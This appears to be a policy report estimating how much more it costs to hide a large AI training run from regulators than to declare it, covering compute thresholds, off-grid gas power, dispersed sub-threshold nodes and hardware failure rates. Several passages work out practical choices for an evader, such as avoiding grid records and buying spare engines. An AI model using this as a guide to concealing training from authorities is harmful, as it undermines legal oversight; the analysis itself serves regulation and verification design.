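# What it costs to train an AI model in secret rather than openly

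## What a covert run is compared with, and how the premium is calculated

A covert run is a large AI training run that a developer or a state hides from an authority, either because the authority forbids it or because the developer should have reported it. A declared run is the same training done openly, under whatever rules apply. Hiding a run usually costs extra. The developer may have to generate its own electricity, split its chips between several places or buy them outside official channels, and it risks being discovered. The cost premium is the cost of the covert run divided by the cost of a declared run that yields an equally good model, so a premium of 3x means the covert run costs three times as much.

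The ratio matters for AI regulation because a reporting requirement that developers can evade for a few percent of their budget will mainly constrain those who intended to comply anyway. Both the numerator and the denominator need to be calculated carefully, and the denominator takes more care than one might expect.

### Training runs, their size and their visibility

An AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets using large amounts of data. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Software running on specialized chips passes text through the model, measures the error in its next-word predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months. This first phase, called pre-training, usually takes most of the computing. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and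 through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For the usual kind of model, the total is close to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens (own calculation). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train xAI's Grok 4, and the computing that goes into the leading models grows about fivefold each year.

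The hardware needed for a training run is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is computing capacity with the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, just under 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a real run fall well short of that peak, and their utilization, the share of peak performance they achieve, might be 40 percent in a well-run cluster. At 40 percent, a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies about 3,200 H100s for 90 days (own calculation).

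Large clusters are conspicuous mainly because they use so much power and have to get rid of the heat. A one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as about a million American homes. Nearly all of that energy leaves the buildings as heat through chillers and cooling towers, which are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a site's power capacity from this equipment and checks the result against permits and company statements. The database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent. Analysts first hear of most sites through announcements, news reports and social media, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* records that they found some sites while looking for a neighboring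 one. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that data centers of frontier scale cannot be hidden.

That seems right for the largest sites, but we can conclude much less about smaller clusters. The database is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the owners in it were trying to hide and it still omits more than half of the world's AI computing. Suppose an H100 with its share of the server draws 1.3 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, the figure Epoch AI uses in its cost model of a data center. The 3,200 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is one of the legal thresholds in force today, then need about 5 megawatts (own calculation). That is the load of some 5,000 homes, or half a percent of a one-gigawatt site.

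### The thresholds that create something to evade

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". The European Commission may change this threshold as technology develops, but its *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, so a developer that plans a run of this size must give notice before the run ends. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that nobody reported.

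These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. A recent amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not delay these powers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed in August.

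California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can pass the threshold after its original run has ended. Models still in training are also covered. According to the law firm Steptoe, a large developer must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, though some provisions start later, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It requires transparency and incident reports but does not require anyone to register a cluster.

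The United States currently has no such federal threshold. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, but it lapsed in January 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, presumably including SB 53. It was only a proposal, and California's law remains in force for now.

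A draft treaty that no state has adopted sets much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any concentration of chips above 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, give inspectors continuing physical access, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt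 a project by other means. Scher and colleagues offer the FLOP figures as examples and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

The table shows the hardware needed to reach each threshold. The chip counts and power figures are this report's own calculations, based on the assumptions already given (40 percent utilization, 90 days, about 1.5 kilowatts per H100 with overheads).

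| Rule | Applies above | H100s for 90 days | Power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 5 kW | Proposal |
| Draft treaty: prohibition | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.5 MW | Proposal |
| EU AI Act: notification | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 5 MW | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 50 MW | In force since January 2026 |

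The European and Californian rules apply to the model and the computation used to train it. A company may own any number of chips, in any number of buildings, and would have to conceal only how much training it did with them. The draft treaty makes the chips themselves reportable, so an evader would have to hide the chips, which changes the cost of evasion. The cap of 16 H100e is restrictive because a single group of that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP (own calculation, at the same utilization).

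### Three baselines for one premium

Suppose a covert run costs $210 million and the same model would cost $100 million to train in a country without any rules. The premium is 2.1x. If the country then adopts a reporting law and compliance (paperwork, safety tests, perhaps monitoring equipment) costs $5 million, the declared run costs $105 million and the premium is 2.0x. If compliance costs $40 million, the premium is 1.5x, although the covert run still costs $210 million. Two analysts can therefore agree on every expense of a covert run and still publish different premiums, because one divides by the cost of an unregulated run and the other by the cost of a regulated one.

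The cost of an unregulated run is the easier denominator, since it can be estimated from market prices alone. It suits engineering questions, such as how much worse dispersed hardware or generator power is. The right denominator for judging whether a firm gains by hiding is the cost of a declared run, including compliance, because the declared run is the option the firm gives up. Under present law the two costs are probably close. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes a developer wait for a permit before training starts, and the cost of tests and paperwork is modest compared with a computing bill of $100 million or more.

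Waiting could widen the gap. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, models a 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening it three months late costs $178 million, and opening it a year late costs $543 million. A regime that delayed declared clusters by a year would therefore reduce their value by a little over 5 percent, and the lost time may matter more than the lost money to a developer in a race.

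The draft treaty permits no declared run above 10^24 FLOP, so there is no declared cost from which to calculate a premium "over the lawful alternative". The covert cost can still be divided by what the run would have cost before the ban. That ratio shows how far an evader's budget stretches. At 3x, it buys a third of the training it would have bought in an open market. The ratio doesn't show whether evasion is worthwhile, which depends on how the full cost of the covert run and the value of the forbidden model compare with the evader's real alternatives of having no such model or training a smaller one within the permitted range. Under the same treaty, a run of 10^23 FLOP falls under the second baseline, since a developer can get approval for it, and a run of 10^25 FLOP falls under the third.

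The comparison always has to be between equally good models. Some covert designs waste operations, so a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over many places may produce a model that a single cluster could match with fewer operations. Comparing the cost per operation would miss this loss. Rahman's simulator therefore converts dispersed computation into the amount of centralized, well-allocated computation that would produce a model of the same quality.

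### What a declared run costs

A run occupies part of a data center for part of a year, so the cost structure of a data center is a fair guide to that of the run's computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* models a typical American facility with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large cloud company and supplied from the grid. The facility costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 percent of the total. Spread over the life of the equipment, and including the cost of capital, these costs come to $8.5 million per megawatt per year.

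The other shares can be calculated from the model's stated inputs. Electricity costs about $0.59 billion a year at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an average load of 71 percent and the 14 percent overhead. The annual cost also includes 24 percent of the price of servers and networking and 13 percent of the price of facilities, which is enough to calculate the two shares separately. The final column shows how much the total rises if one item alone becomes 40 percent more expensive.

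| Item | Share of annual cost | Added to the total if 40% dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | 60% | 24% |
| Networking | about 8% | 3% |
| Buildings, substations, cabling | about 21% | 8% |
| Electricity | about 7% | 3% |
| Maintenance, site staff, taxes, water | about 4% | 2% |

Except for the servers' share, these percentages are this report's own calculations from rounded inputs and could be off by a point or two. They also depend on the assumed life of the chips. If servers last three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity falls below 5 percent of it. If they last seven, the annual cost is $7 billion and electricity's share is a little over 8 percent.

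Other sources put the cost of power higher. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports figures that Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, gave in 2026 for a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. He put the power bill at $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation at six times that. Power is then 14 percent of the two combined, and somewhat less once buildings and staff are included. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's figure must come from the assumed price and load, since $1.3 billion would pay for a full gigawatt around the clock at nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (own calculation). A range of 10 to 15 percent for power is therefore on the high side, which suits an estimate meant not to understate what an evader pays for electricity.

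Chips make up about half of the hardware cost. Rahman estimates the price of a cluster by multiplying the chip price by 1.64 to get a complete server, then by 1.23 to get a connected cluster. A black-market markup would therefore apply to about a third of the total cost if only the bare chips carry it, or 60 percent if the evader has to buy whole servers that way.

The data-center model counts only the staff who run the building, so the pay of the researchers who design the AI model is an additional cost. How large it is relative to the cost of computing depends on the size of the run. An earlier version of the data-center model, with H100 servers, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the computing for a final run costs about $11 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $110 million at 10^26 FLOP (own calculation, excluding experiments and failed attempts). A hypothetical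 but plausible team of a hundred researchers, each paid $500,000 a year, would cost $25 million over six months. That is more than twice the cost of computing for the smaller run and less than a quarter of it for the larger one.

### The share rule

An item's own premium raises the total only by that item's share. If power is 10 to 15 percent of the cost of a run and a covert site pays 40 percent more for it, the run becomes 4 to 6 percent dearer. With Epoch AI's share of 7 percent, it becomes about 3 percent dearer. Written out, with s for each item's share of the declared cost and p for the ratio of its covert to its declared price, the shares adding up to 1:

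total premium = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' results fit this rule. In their model, a 25 percent rise in the price of electricity costs the 100-megawatt site $110 million, a 50 percent rise costs $221 million, and a doubling costs $441 million, or 4.4 percent of the site's value. (They measure lost value over twelve years and beyond, so the percentage is not quite a cost share, but it is about as small.) The price of electricity alone can therefore hardly deter a covert run. A 40 percent markup on servers, by contrast, adds 24 percent to the cost.

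The rule holds only when the developer uses the same quantities of everything as in a declared run and pays more for some of them. When hiding makes the hardware less productive, the developer needs more hardware, buildings and power, which multiplies the total cost. If a covert run gets half as much useful training out of each chip as a declared one, the premium is 2x before any markups. Adding the 4 to 6 percent for power brings it to about 2.1x. Efficiency losses therefore raise the premium by an order of magnitude more than markups on small items do, and an estimate that omits them will be far too low.

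### Three designs for a covert run

What a developer pays extra for depends on how it arranges the chips. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

- **One large hidden site.** All the chips stand together, as in a declared run, and train just as efficiently. The premium comes from power, construction and secrecy, and the site is as visible as its size makes it.
- **A few medium sites.** Each holds hundreds or thousands of chips and is less conspicuous than the whole. The developer pays for several buildings and crews, and for some loss of efficiency because the sites have to exchange their results over long distances.
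- **Many nodes below the reporting threshold.** A node is one self-contained group of chips at one place in a dispersed network. Under the draft treaty it could hold at most 16 H100e, so a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would take at least 20 nodes and one of 10^25 FLOP at least 200, before any loss of efficiency (own calculation). That loss is the main expense.

The last design makes sense only where the law sets a threshold for the number of chips in a cluster. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does, so a firm that wanted to understate its training to EU or California regulators would have little reason to spread its hardware across hundreds of sites.

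Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that to rule out undeclared training, states must account for the use of every known data center and also establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large dispersed collections of chips. The three designs fall under the second task. The first task applies to a developer that trains a forbidden model inside a registered facility, under cover of permitted work. Such a developer pays almost nothing extra for power or buildings, and its other extra costs depend on how closely inspectors can account for the chips' time.

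Published estimates cover only parts of the premium. Rahman provides the most direct one, estimating that at 10^25 FLOP, the hardware for a run spread across many small nodes on an ordinary internet connection costs about three times as much as the hardware for a centralized run. The Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimates the cost of more expensive electricity and delay, but for lawful sites. Epoch AI supplies the denominator, the cost of working openly. Both Baker and colleagues and Scher and colleagues describe how states could detect a covert run, but do not calculate what it would cost the evader. No published figure combines hardware, power, sites, staff, illicit chips and the risk of punishment. The existing figures cannot be added together until each is converted to a share of the cost of the same declared run, because Rahman's is a ratio of hardware prices, the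 Carnegie study's is a loss of value over a site's life, and Epoch AI's is an annual cost.

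## Generating electricity off the grid

Electricity is the easiest part of the extra cost of training in secret to price, because many developers with nothing to hide now generate their own. A developer that wants to conceal a training run has a further reason to do so. A grid connection of several megawatts requires an application to a utility and a meter, and an authority may be able to demand the records of both. Electricity generated on the user's own site, usually from natural gas, is called behind-the-meter power. Published estimates of its cost range from about $50 to more than $300 per megawatt-hour (MWh), compared with roughly $90 from the grid. The range is wide mostly because the estimates include different things.

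### What goes into a megawatt-hour

Analysts compare power plants by levelized cost, which is the cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it delivers over its life, with future dollars and future output both discounted. The US Energy Information Administration gives the standard inputs in EIA's *Levelized Cost of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026): capital, fixed upkeep, variable costs including fuel, financing, and the share of the time the plant runs. For a gas plant they combine as follows:

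cost per MWh = (yearly capital charge + fixed upkeep) ÷ MWh per year + fuel per MWh × gas price + variable upkeep

The owner pays the capital charge whether or not the plant runs, so each MWh costs more from a plant that rarely runs. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual survey by the investment bank, puts the cost of power from gas plants that run only at peak demand at $144 to $276 per MWh. Power from combined-cycle plants, which run for much more of the year and burn less fuel per MWh, costs $51 to $129 per MWh.

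In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) model a server with eight H100s that draws 7.3 kilowatts on average while training and 8.5 at its peak. At that ratio, the 5-megawatt site that could train a model of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would average 86 percent of its peak load. If it stayed busy all year, it would use about 37,700 MWh. Two 2.5-megawatt gas engines would cover the peak, with a third as a spare.

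Most of the other inputs come from Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), a study of data-center power by the Dutch bank's research arm. Engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed, burn 8,000 to 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, and recover their cost over ten years. Gas costs $4.00 to $4.50 per million Btu. The example uses the midpoints of these ranges and adds its own assumptions of 8 percent financing and $15 per MWh for upkeep.

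| Component | Own calculation | $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | 7,500 kW × $1,850 = $13.9 million, or $2.07 million a year for ten years | 55 |
| Gas | 8.5 million Btu × $4.25 | 36 |
| Upkeep | Assumed | 15 |
| Total | | 106 |

The spare engine accounts for $18 of this. Without it, the power would cost $88, slightly less than the $90 to $95 that Rabobank gives for grid power. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, also give redundancy as the main reason on-site power costs more. The American grid delivers power 99.93 percent of the time by drawing on thousands of generators, and an isolated site has to approach that reliability with a handful. Their example 200-megawatt site has 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, 43 percent more capacity than the load, which is enough to cover a breakdown and scheduled maintenance at the same time. The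 5-megawatt site would need a fourth engine to do the same, which would bring its capacity to double the load and raise the price to $124 (own calculation).

The price of the electricity is sensitive to how long and how steadily the plant runs. It is $143 if the owner has to recover the cost of the three engines in five years, and $161 if the site is idle half the time. Each $1 increase in the price of gas per million Btu adds $8.50.

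### Engines, turbines, fuel cells and solar panels

Other technologies let a developer choose between getting power cheaply and getting it early. The table's times and most of its capital costs come from Rabobank, Pandey and colleagues, and Newkirk and colleagues. The costs per MWh of the first three technologies come from Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026), which follows plants through their overhauls and calculates the average cost after a given number of years.

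| Technology | Capital cost per kW | Cost per MWh | Time from order to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | $107 after 5 years | 1–2 years |
| Small gas turbines | $1,500–2,000 | $106 after 5 years | 1–3 years |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $2,300–2,500 | $101 after 5 years, $55 after 15 | 3–7 years |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | $97 before upkeep and spares (own calculation) | About 3 months |
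| Solar with batteries | About $7,900 per kW of load (own calculation) | $130–330 | About 2 years |

A combined-cycle plant uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, so it gets far more electricity from the same gas. It is the cheapest source of firm power over a long life, but it suits large sites. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, combined cycle is the best choice only above about 180 megawatts, and then only where gas is expensive. The heavy turbines are also scarce. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the earliest delivery slots are now past 2030. Small covert sites are therefore left with engines, small turbines or fuel cells.

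Fuel cells convert gas to electricity without burning it. They arrive fastest and need less gas than engines, but their capital cost is about twice as high. Excluding upkeep and spares, power costs $97 per MWh from fuel cells and $73 from engines. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a fuel cell stack wears out in five to six years.

Solar power needs no fuel supply, but it needs a lot of equipment. In S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), a hypothetical 627-megawatt site in West Texas needs 2,705 megawatts of panels, 4.3 times its load, and 903 megawatts of ten-hour batteries. At the same ratio, a 5-megawatt site would need about 90 acres for the panels alone, assuming 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, as Newkirk and colleagues do (own calculation). Adding a little gas power reduces the need for batteries. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025)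 proposes 90 percent solar and 10 percent gas, with the gas reserved for the rare long stretches of poor sun that would otherwise determine the size of the battery.

### Why the estimates disagree

Rabobank puts on-site gas power at $100 to $165 per MWh. The low end assumes cheap gas, few spare units and a long period of use, and the high end assumes the opposite. The worked example falls near the bottom of the range because it spreads the cost of the engines over the full ten years.

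Published cost figures for combined-cycle power differ by more than a factor of two. S&P Global estimates $61 per MWh. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) finds that a combined-cycle plant produces electricity at $47 per MWh, but that a complete site pays about $114 for its energy, compared with $92 from the grid. The $47 is the cost at the plant's own terminals, and no data center can buy at that price. The complete-site figure includes standby charges, the fees a utility collects for keeping a connection ready. The S&P Global estimate does not include a spare plant, and its analysts note that a single combined-cycle plant would be down unexpectedly 2 percent of the time and for maintenance another 7 percent, or 788 hours a year in total. The $61 therefore buys less reliable power than the grid supplies, and Curcio's $114 is the better guide to what a working site pays.

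Low gas prices can make on-site generation cheaper than grid power. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) compares power supplies for a Texas data center at 2023 prices, when gas cost $2.63 per million Btu. An on-site combined-cycle plant came to $55.6 million a year and grid power to $75.9 million.

The solar estimates differ just as widely for the same region. S&P Global estimates $130 per MWh for West Texas, while Newkirk and colleagues estimate $270 to $330. S&P Global sized its system for average days and accepts shortfalls when several cloudy days come in a row. Newkirk and colleagues required full power in 99 percent of hours, and found that the worst five-day stretch of weather affects the cost much more than annual sunshine does. Two of their sites get almost the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210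 per MWh at the one in dry western Colorado and $610 at the one in foggy northern California.

Newkirk and colleagues also estimate that power from gas plants of 10 to 20 megawatts, the size that seems most relevant to a small hidden site, costs $250 to $300 per MWh. That is probably too high for such a site, because their model includes turbines but not gas engines, which suit small loads better, and because the Colorado site behind the figure pays $7.70 per million Btu for gas. Based on their estimate of how the cost of small-turbine power changes with fuel prices, gas at $4.25 would lower the cost by about $40 per MWh (own calculation). That still leaves more than $200, so a developer that could get only turbines would pay at least twice the grid price.

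### What expensive power adds to a run

The share rule converts these prices into additions to the total cost of a run. The table uses both Epoch AI's 7 percent share for electricity and the higher range of 10 to 15 percent. Where an estimate has no single grid price to compare with, the table uses Curcio's $92. The table also includes an estimate for gas engines from Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers*, which compares them with unusually cheap grid power. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

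| Estimate | On-site, $ per MWh | Grid, $ per MWh | Added if power is 7% of cost | Added if power is 10–15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, gas engines | 106 | 92 | 1% | 1.5–2.3% |
| Rabobank, most favorable | 100 | 95 | 0.4% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Rabobank, least favorable | 165 | 90 | 6% | 8–12.5% |
| Curcio, complete gas site | 114 | 92 | 1.7% | 2.4–3.6% |
| S&P Global, combined cycle | 61 | 92 | −2.4% | −3.4 to −5.1% |
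| S&P Global, solar with batteries | 130 | 92 | 3% | 4–6% |
| Modo Energy, gas engines | 125 | 66 | 6% | 9–13% |
| Newkirk and colleagues, small turbines | 250–300 | 92 | 12–16% | 17–34% |

The last column overstates the effect somewhat. An electricity share near 15 percent implies expensive grid power, and a developer whose grid power is expensive loses less by leaving the grid. Rabobank's extremes give a range of 0.5 to 12.5 percent, but the upper end combines the highest on-site price with the largest share. An addition of 1 to 6 percent seems more realistic for a site that can get gas engines and run them heavily for years. If inefficient training makes a run use more energy, the developer also pays the higher price on every extra MWh.

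### Declared data centers pay for it as well

These percentages compare on-site power with the grid, so they measure a cost of hiding only if the declared run would have used the grid. That may no longer be true for the largest sites. Rabobank reports that a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build and a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months, so developers pay for their own generation so that finished buildings don't sit without power. Modo Energy estimates the extra cost at 2 to 6 percent of the revenue in recent computing contracts, which is small compared with the value of starting a year earlier.

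Announced plans for data centers to generate their own power have grown quickly. *Bypassing the Grid*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, counted 46 American data centers planning to do so, with 56 gigawatts of planned capacity. By July the count was 59 data centers and about 90 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Rabobank puts the power plants announced for American data centers at more than 130 gigawatts.

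Much less capacity is running. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that on-site gas plants at data centers supplied 2 gigawatts worldwide, and that another 7.5 gigawatts were under construction. That month S&P Global knew of only six operating data centers that used on-site gas, about 1 gigawatt in all. Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026.

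Forecasts of what developers will build fall between those extremes. S&P Global's energy analysts, whom Rabobank cites, allowed for permits, equipment orders, fuel contracts and realistic phasing, and expected 22 to 32 gigawatts of on-site generation by 2030, roughly a quarter of new data-center capacity. SemiAnalysis expects far more. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that by 2028, behind-the-meter power will serve over half of the capacity added each year, and Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders. About 20 of those gigawatts were ordered in the second quarter of 2026, after S&P Global's forecast, which now looks low. But the orders overstate what will be built, because they include spare units and some buyers don't yet have a site for their turbines.

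Leading AI developers also plan to use off-grid power. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment on more than 500 gas engines without a grid connection, and Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. If a declared run would take place at a site like these, a covert run on similar engines would cost no more to power. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, grid power is still the better comparison, because a declared developer can rent 5 megawatts in an existing grid-connected data center.

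The boom has made private power plants beside data centers common, so the presence of one is little evidence of its owner's intentions. But projects that generate power on site still appear in public records. Cleanview found its projects through permits and equipment deals, and identified specific deals at about two-thirds of them. Holbrook and colleagues follow projects through air permits and pipeline applications.

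### What only a hidden site pays

Most declared projects treat on-site power as temporary. S&P Global (2026) observed in June that large cloud companies "ultimately prefer the reliability and economics of grid power", and their engines become backup units once the grid connection arrives. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent availability on their own power and expect another "nine" once the grid can back them up. A covert site that avoids the grid has no such backup and can't switch to cheaper power later. It also can't save money by reusing its engines in place of the diesel backup generators that a connected site would otherwise have to buy.

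Operating off the grid has already caused problems at data centers that aren't secret. Axios reports that the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, and it had to run on diesel generators. Part of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, also reportedly went offline for days at a time because of power and cooling problems. Swings in demand are another problem. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to protect its turbines. The worked example doesn't include batteries, so $106 is somewhat low for any off-grid site, declared or covert.

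Training tolerates interruptions better than a service with customers does, and Pandey and colleagues argue that a training site can do without much of the redundancy. But some redundancy is worth buying. If engines are out of service 9 percent of the time, as S&P Global assumes for a combined-cycle plant, a site without spares loses about 9 percent of its training time while still paying for chips and buildings. The spare engine in the example adds only 1.4 to 3 percent to the cost of the run (own calculation), so the evader should buy it. Newkirk and colleagues reach a similar result by valuing the lost computing. They find that raising availability from 90 to 99 percent is worth about $200 per MWh, and that each further nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. A covert site should therefore aim for about 99 percent availability.

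Financing may cost an evader more than reliability does. Holbrook and colleagues explain that lenders want a long-term contract with a creditworthy customer before they pay for a power plant, and a developer that conceals the purpose of its site will struggle to show them one. Lazard's average cost of electricity from a combined-cycle plant rises from $74 to $105 per MWh as the cost of capital goes from 4.2 to 10 percent. An evader must also expect to lose the plant early, because the site is discovered or has to move. The engines are the smaller part of that loss, since the site's three engines are worth $14 million and its 3,200 chips about $100 million, at the roughly $31,000 per H100 implied by Scher and colleagues' figures.

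In the worst case for the 5-megawatt example, the evader needs the fourth engine, pays 15 percent for capital and has to write the plant off in five years. Power then costs about $198 per MWh, a little over twice the grid price, and the run costs 8 to 17 percent more than one on grid power. It costs 7 to 15 percent more than a declared run that already generates its own electricity at $106 per MWh (own calculations). A state that can supply a site from its own power plants avoids most of this extra cost.

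## Using many small sites: construction, staff, idle hardware and delay

Off-grid electricity adds a few percent to the cost of a run at a single site. A developer that splits the same chips among several sites must also pay for a building, cooling, spare machines and repair staff at each one. The 3,200 H100s in the earlier example, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, could stand in one building, in four buildings with 800 chips each, or in 200 rooms with 16 chips each, the largest group that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The chips cost about $45 million a year to own and run, at the rate in the earlier H100 version of Epoch AI's cost model (own calculation). Slow connections between sites also make the training itself less efficient, which is a separate and larger cost.

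### Buildings and cooling

Large data centers are probably cheaper per megawatt than small ones, but public figures don't show by how much. The yearly cost per megawatt is 21 percent lower in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site than in an earlier version for a 100-megawatt site (own calculation). Size explains only part of that gap, because the later version also assumes newer servers and updated prices.

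*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the land and buildings for a one-gigawatt site at $7 billion to $12 billion, or $7 to $12 per watt. Epoch AI's model implies nearly $14 per watt with substations and cabling included (own calculation). Costs also vary by location. TechRepublic's *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits* reports $15.2 per watt in Tokyo and $14.2 in Zurich, from an index by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. The consultancy cautions in *Data centre construction cost trends* that extensive benchmark data for AI sites isn't available yet.

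None of these sources gives a price for a site of 5 megawatts or less. Buildings make up about 21 percent of the run's cost, so assuming a small site costs 25 to 50 percent more per megawatt than a very large one, the run would cost 5 to 10 percent more. The estimate is even less certain for a 16-chip node, which draws about 24 kilowatts and needs a fitted-out room rather than a new building. Housing it could cost more or less per megawatt than a large site.

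Cooling affects the total cost less. If cooling and other overheads add 30 to 50 percent to the computing equipment's electricity use at a small site (also an assumption), instead of Epoch AI's 14 percent, the site uses 14 to 32 percent more electricity for the same work. That raises the total cost by 1 to 2 percent if electricity is 7 percent of it, and by up to 5 percent if electricity is 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find a similarly small effect from climate, whose impact on cooling efficiency costs their 100-megawatt American site $60 million, or 0.6 percent of the site's value.

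### How often the machines fail

The best public record of failures in a large run is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports that the training of Llama 3.1-405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, so there was one interruption for every 50,700 chip-hours (own calculation). Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, chip memory 72 and software bugs 54. Rahman counts all 419 as hardware failures, but Meta attributes only about 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The distinction matters for a dispersed network because an operator can fix a software bug remotely.

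At Meta's rate, a 16-chip node has an interruption every 132 days and a hardware failure every 169 days. The table applies these rates to larger networks. Two of them are the cheapest that Rahman's simulator found for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. These two networks train for about two years, so they need fewer nodes than a 90-day run. All the failure counts are this report's own calculations.

| Network | Chips | Interruptions in 30 days | Of these, hardware |
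|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 16 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Rahman, 10^25 FLOP: 34 nodes | 544 | 8 | 6 |
| 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP: 200 nodes | 3,200 | 45 | 35 |
| Rahman, 10^26 FLOP: 4,706 nodes | 75,296 | 1,070 | 830 |

Other operators' records give different rates, mostly because they count different events. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 newer B200 chips that had 17 failures in 55 days, a rate about 30 percent higher than Meta's. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports a failure every 67 hours for each server, but an average recovery time of only 0.3 hours. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) counts only crashes of a whole server, which affected about 2 percent of IBM's eight-chip servers in an average month and 5 percent in the worst.

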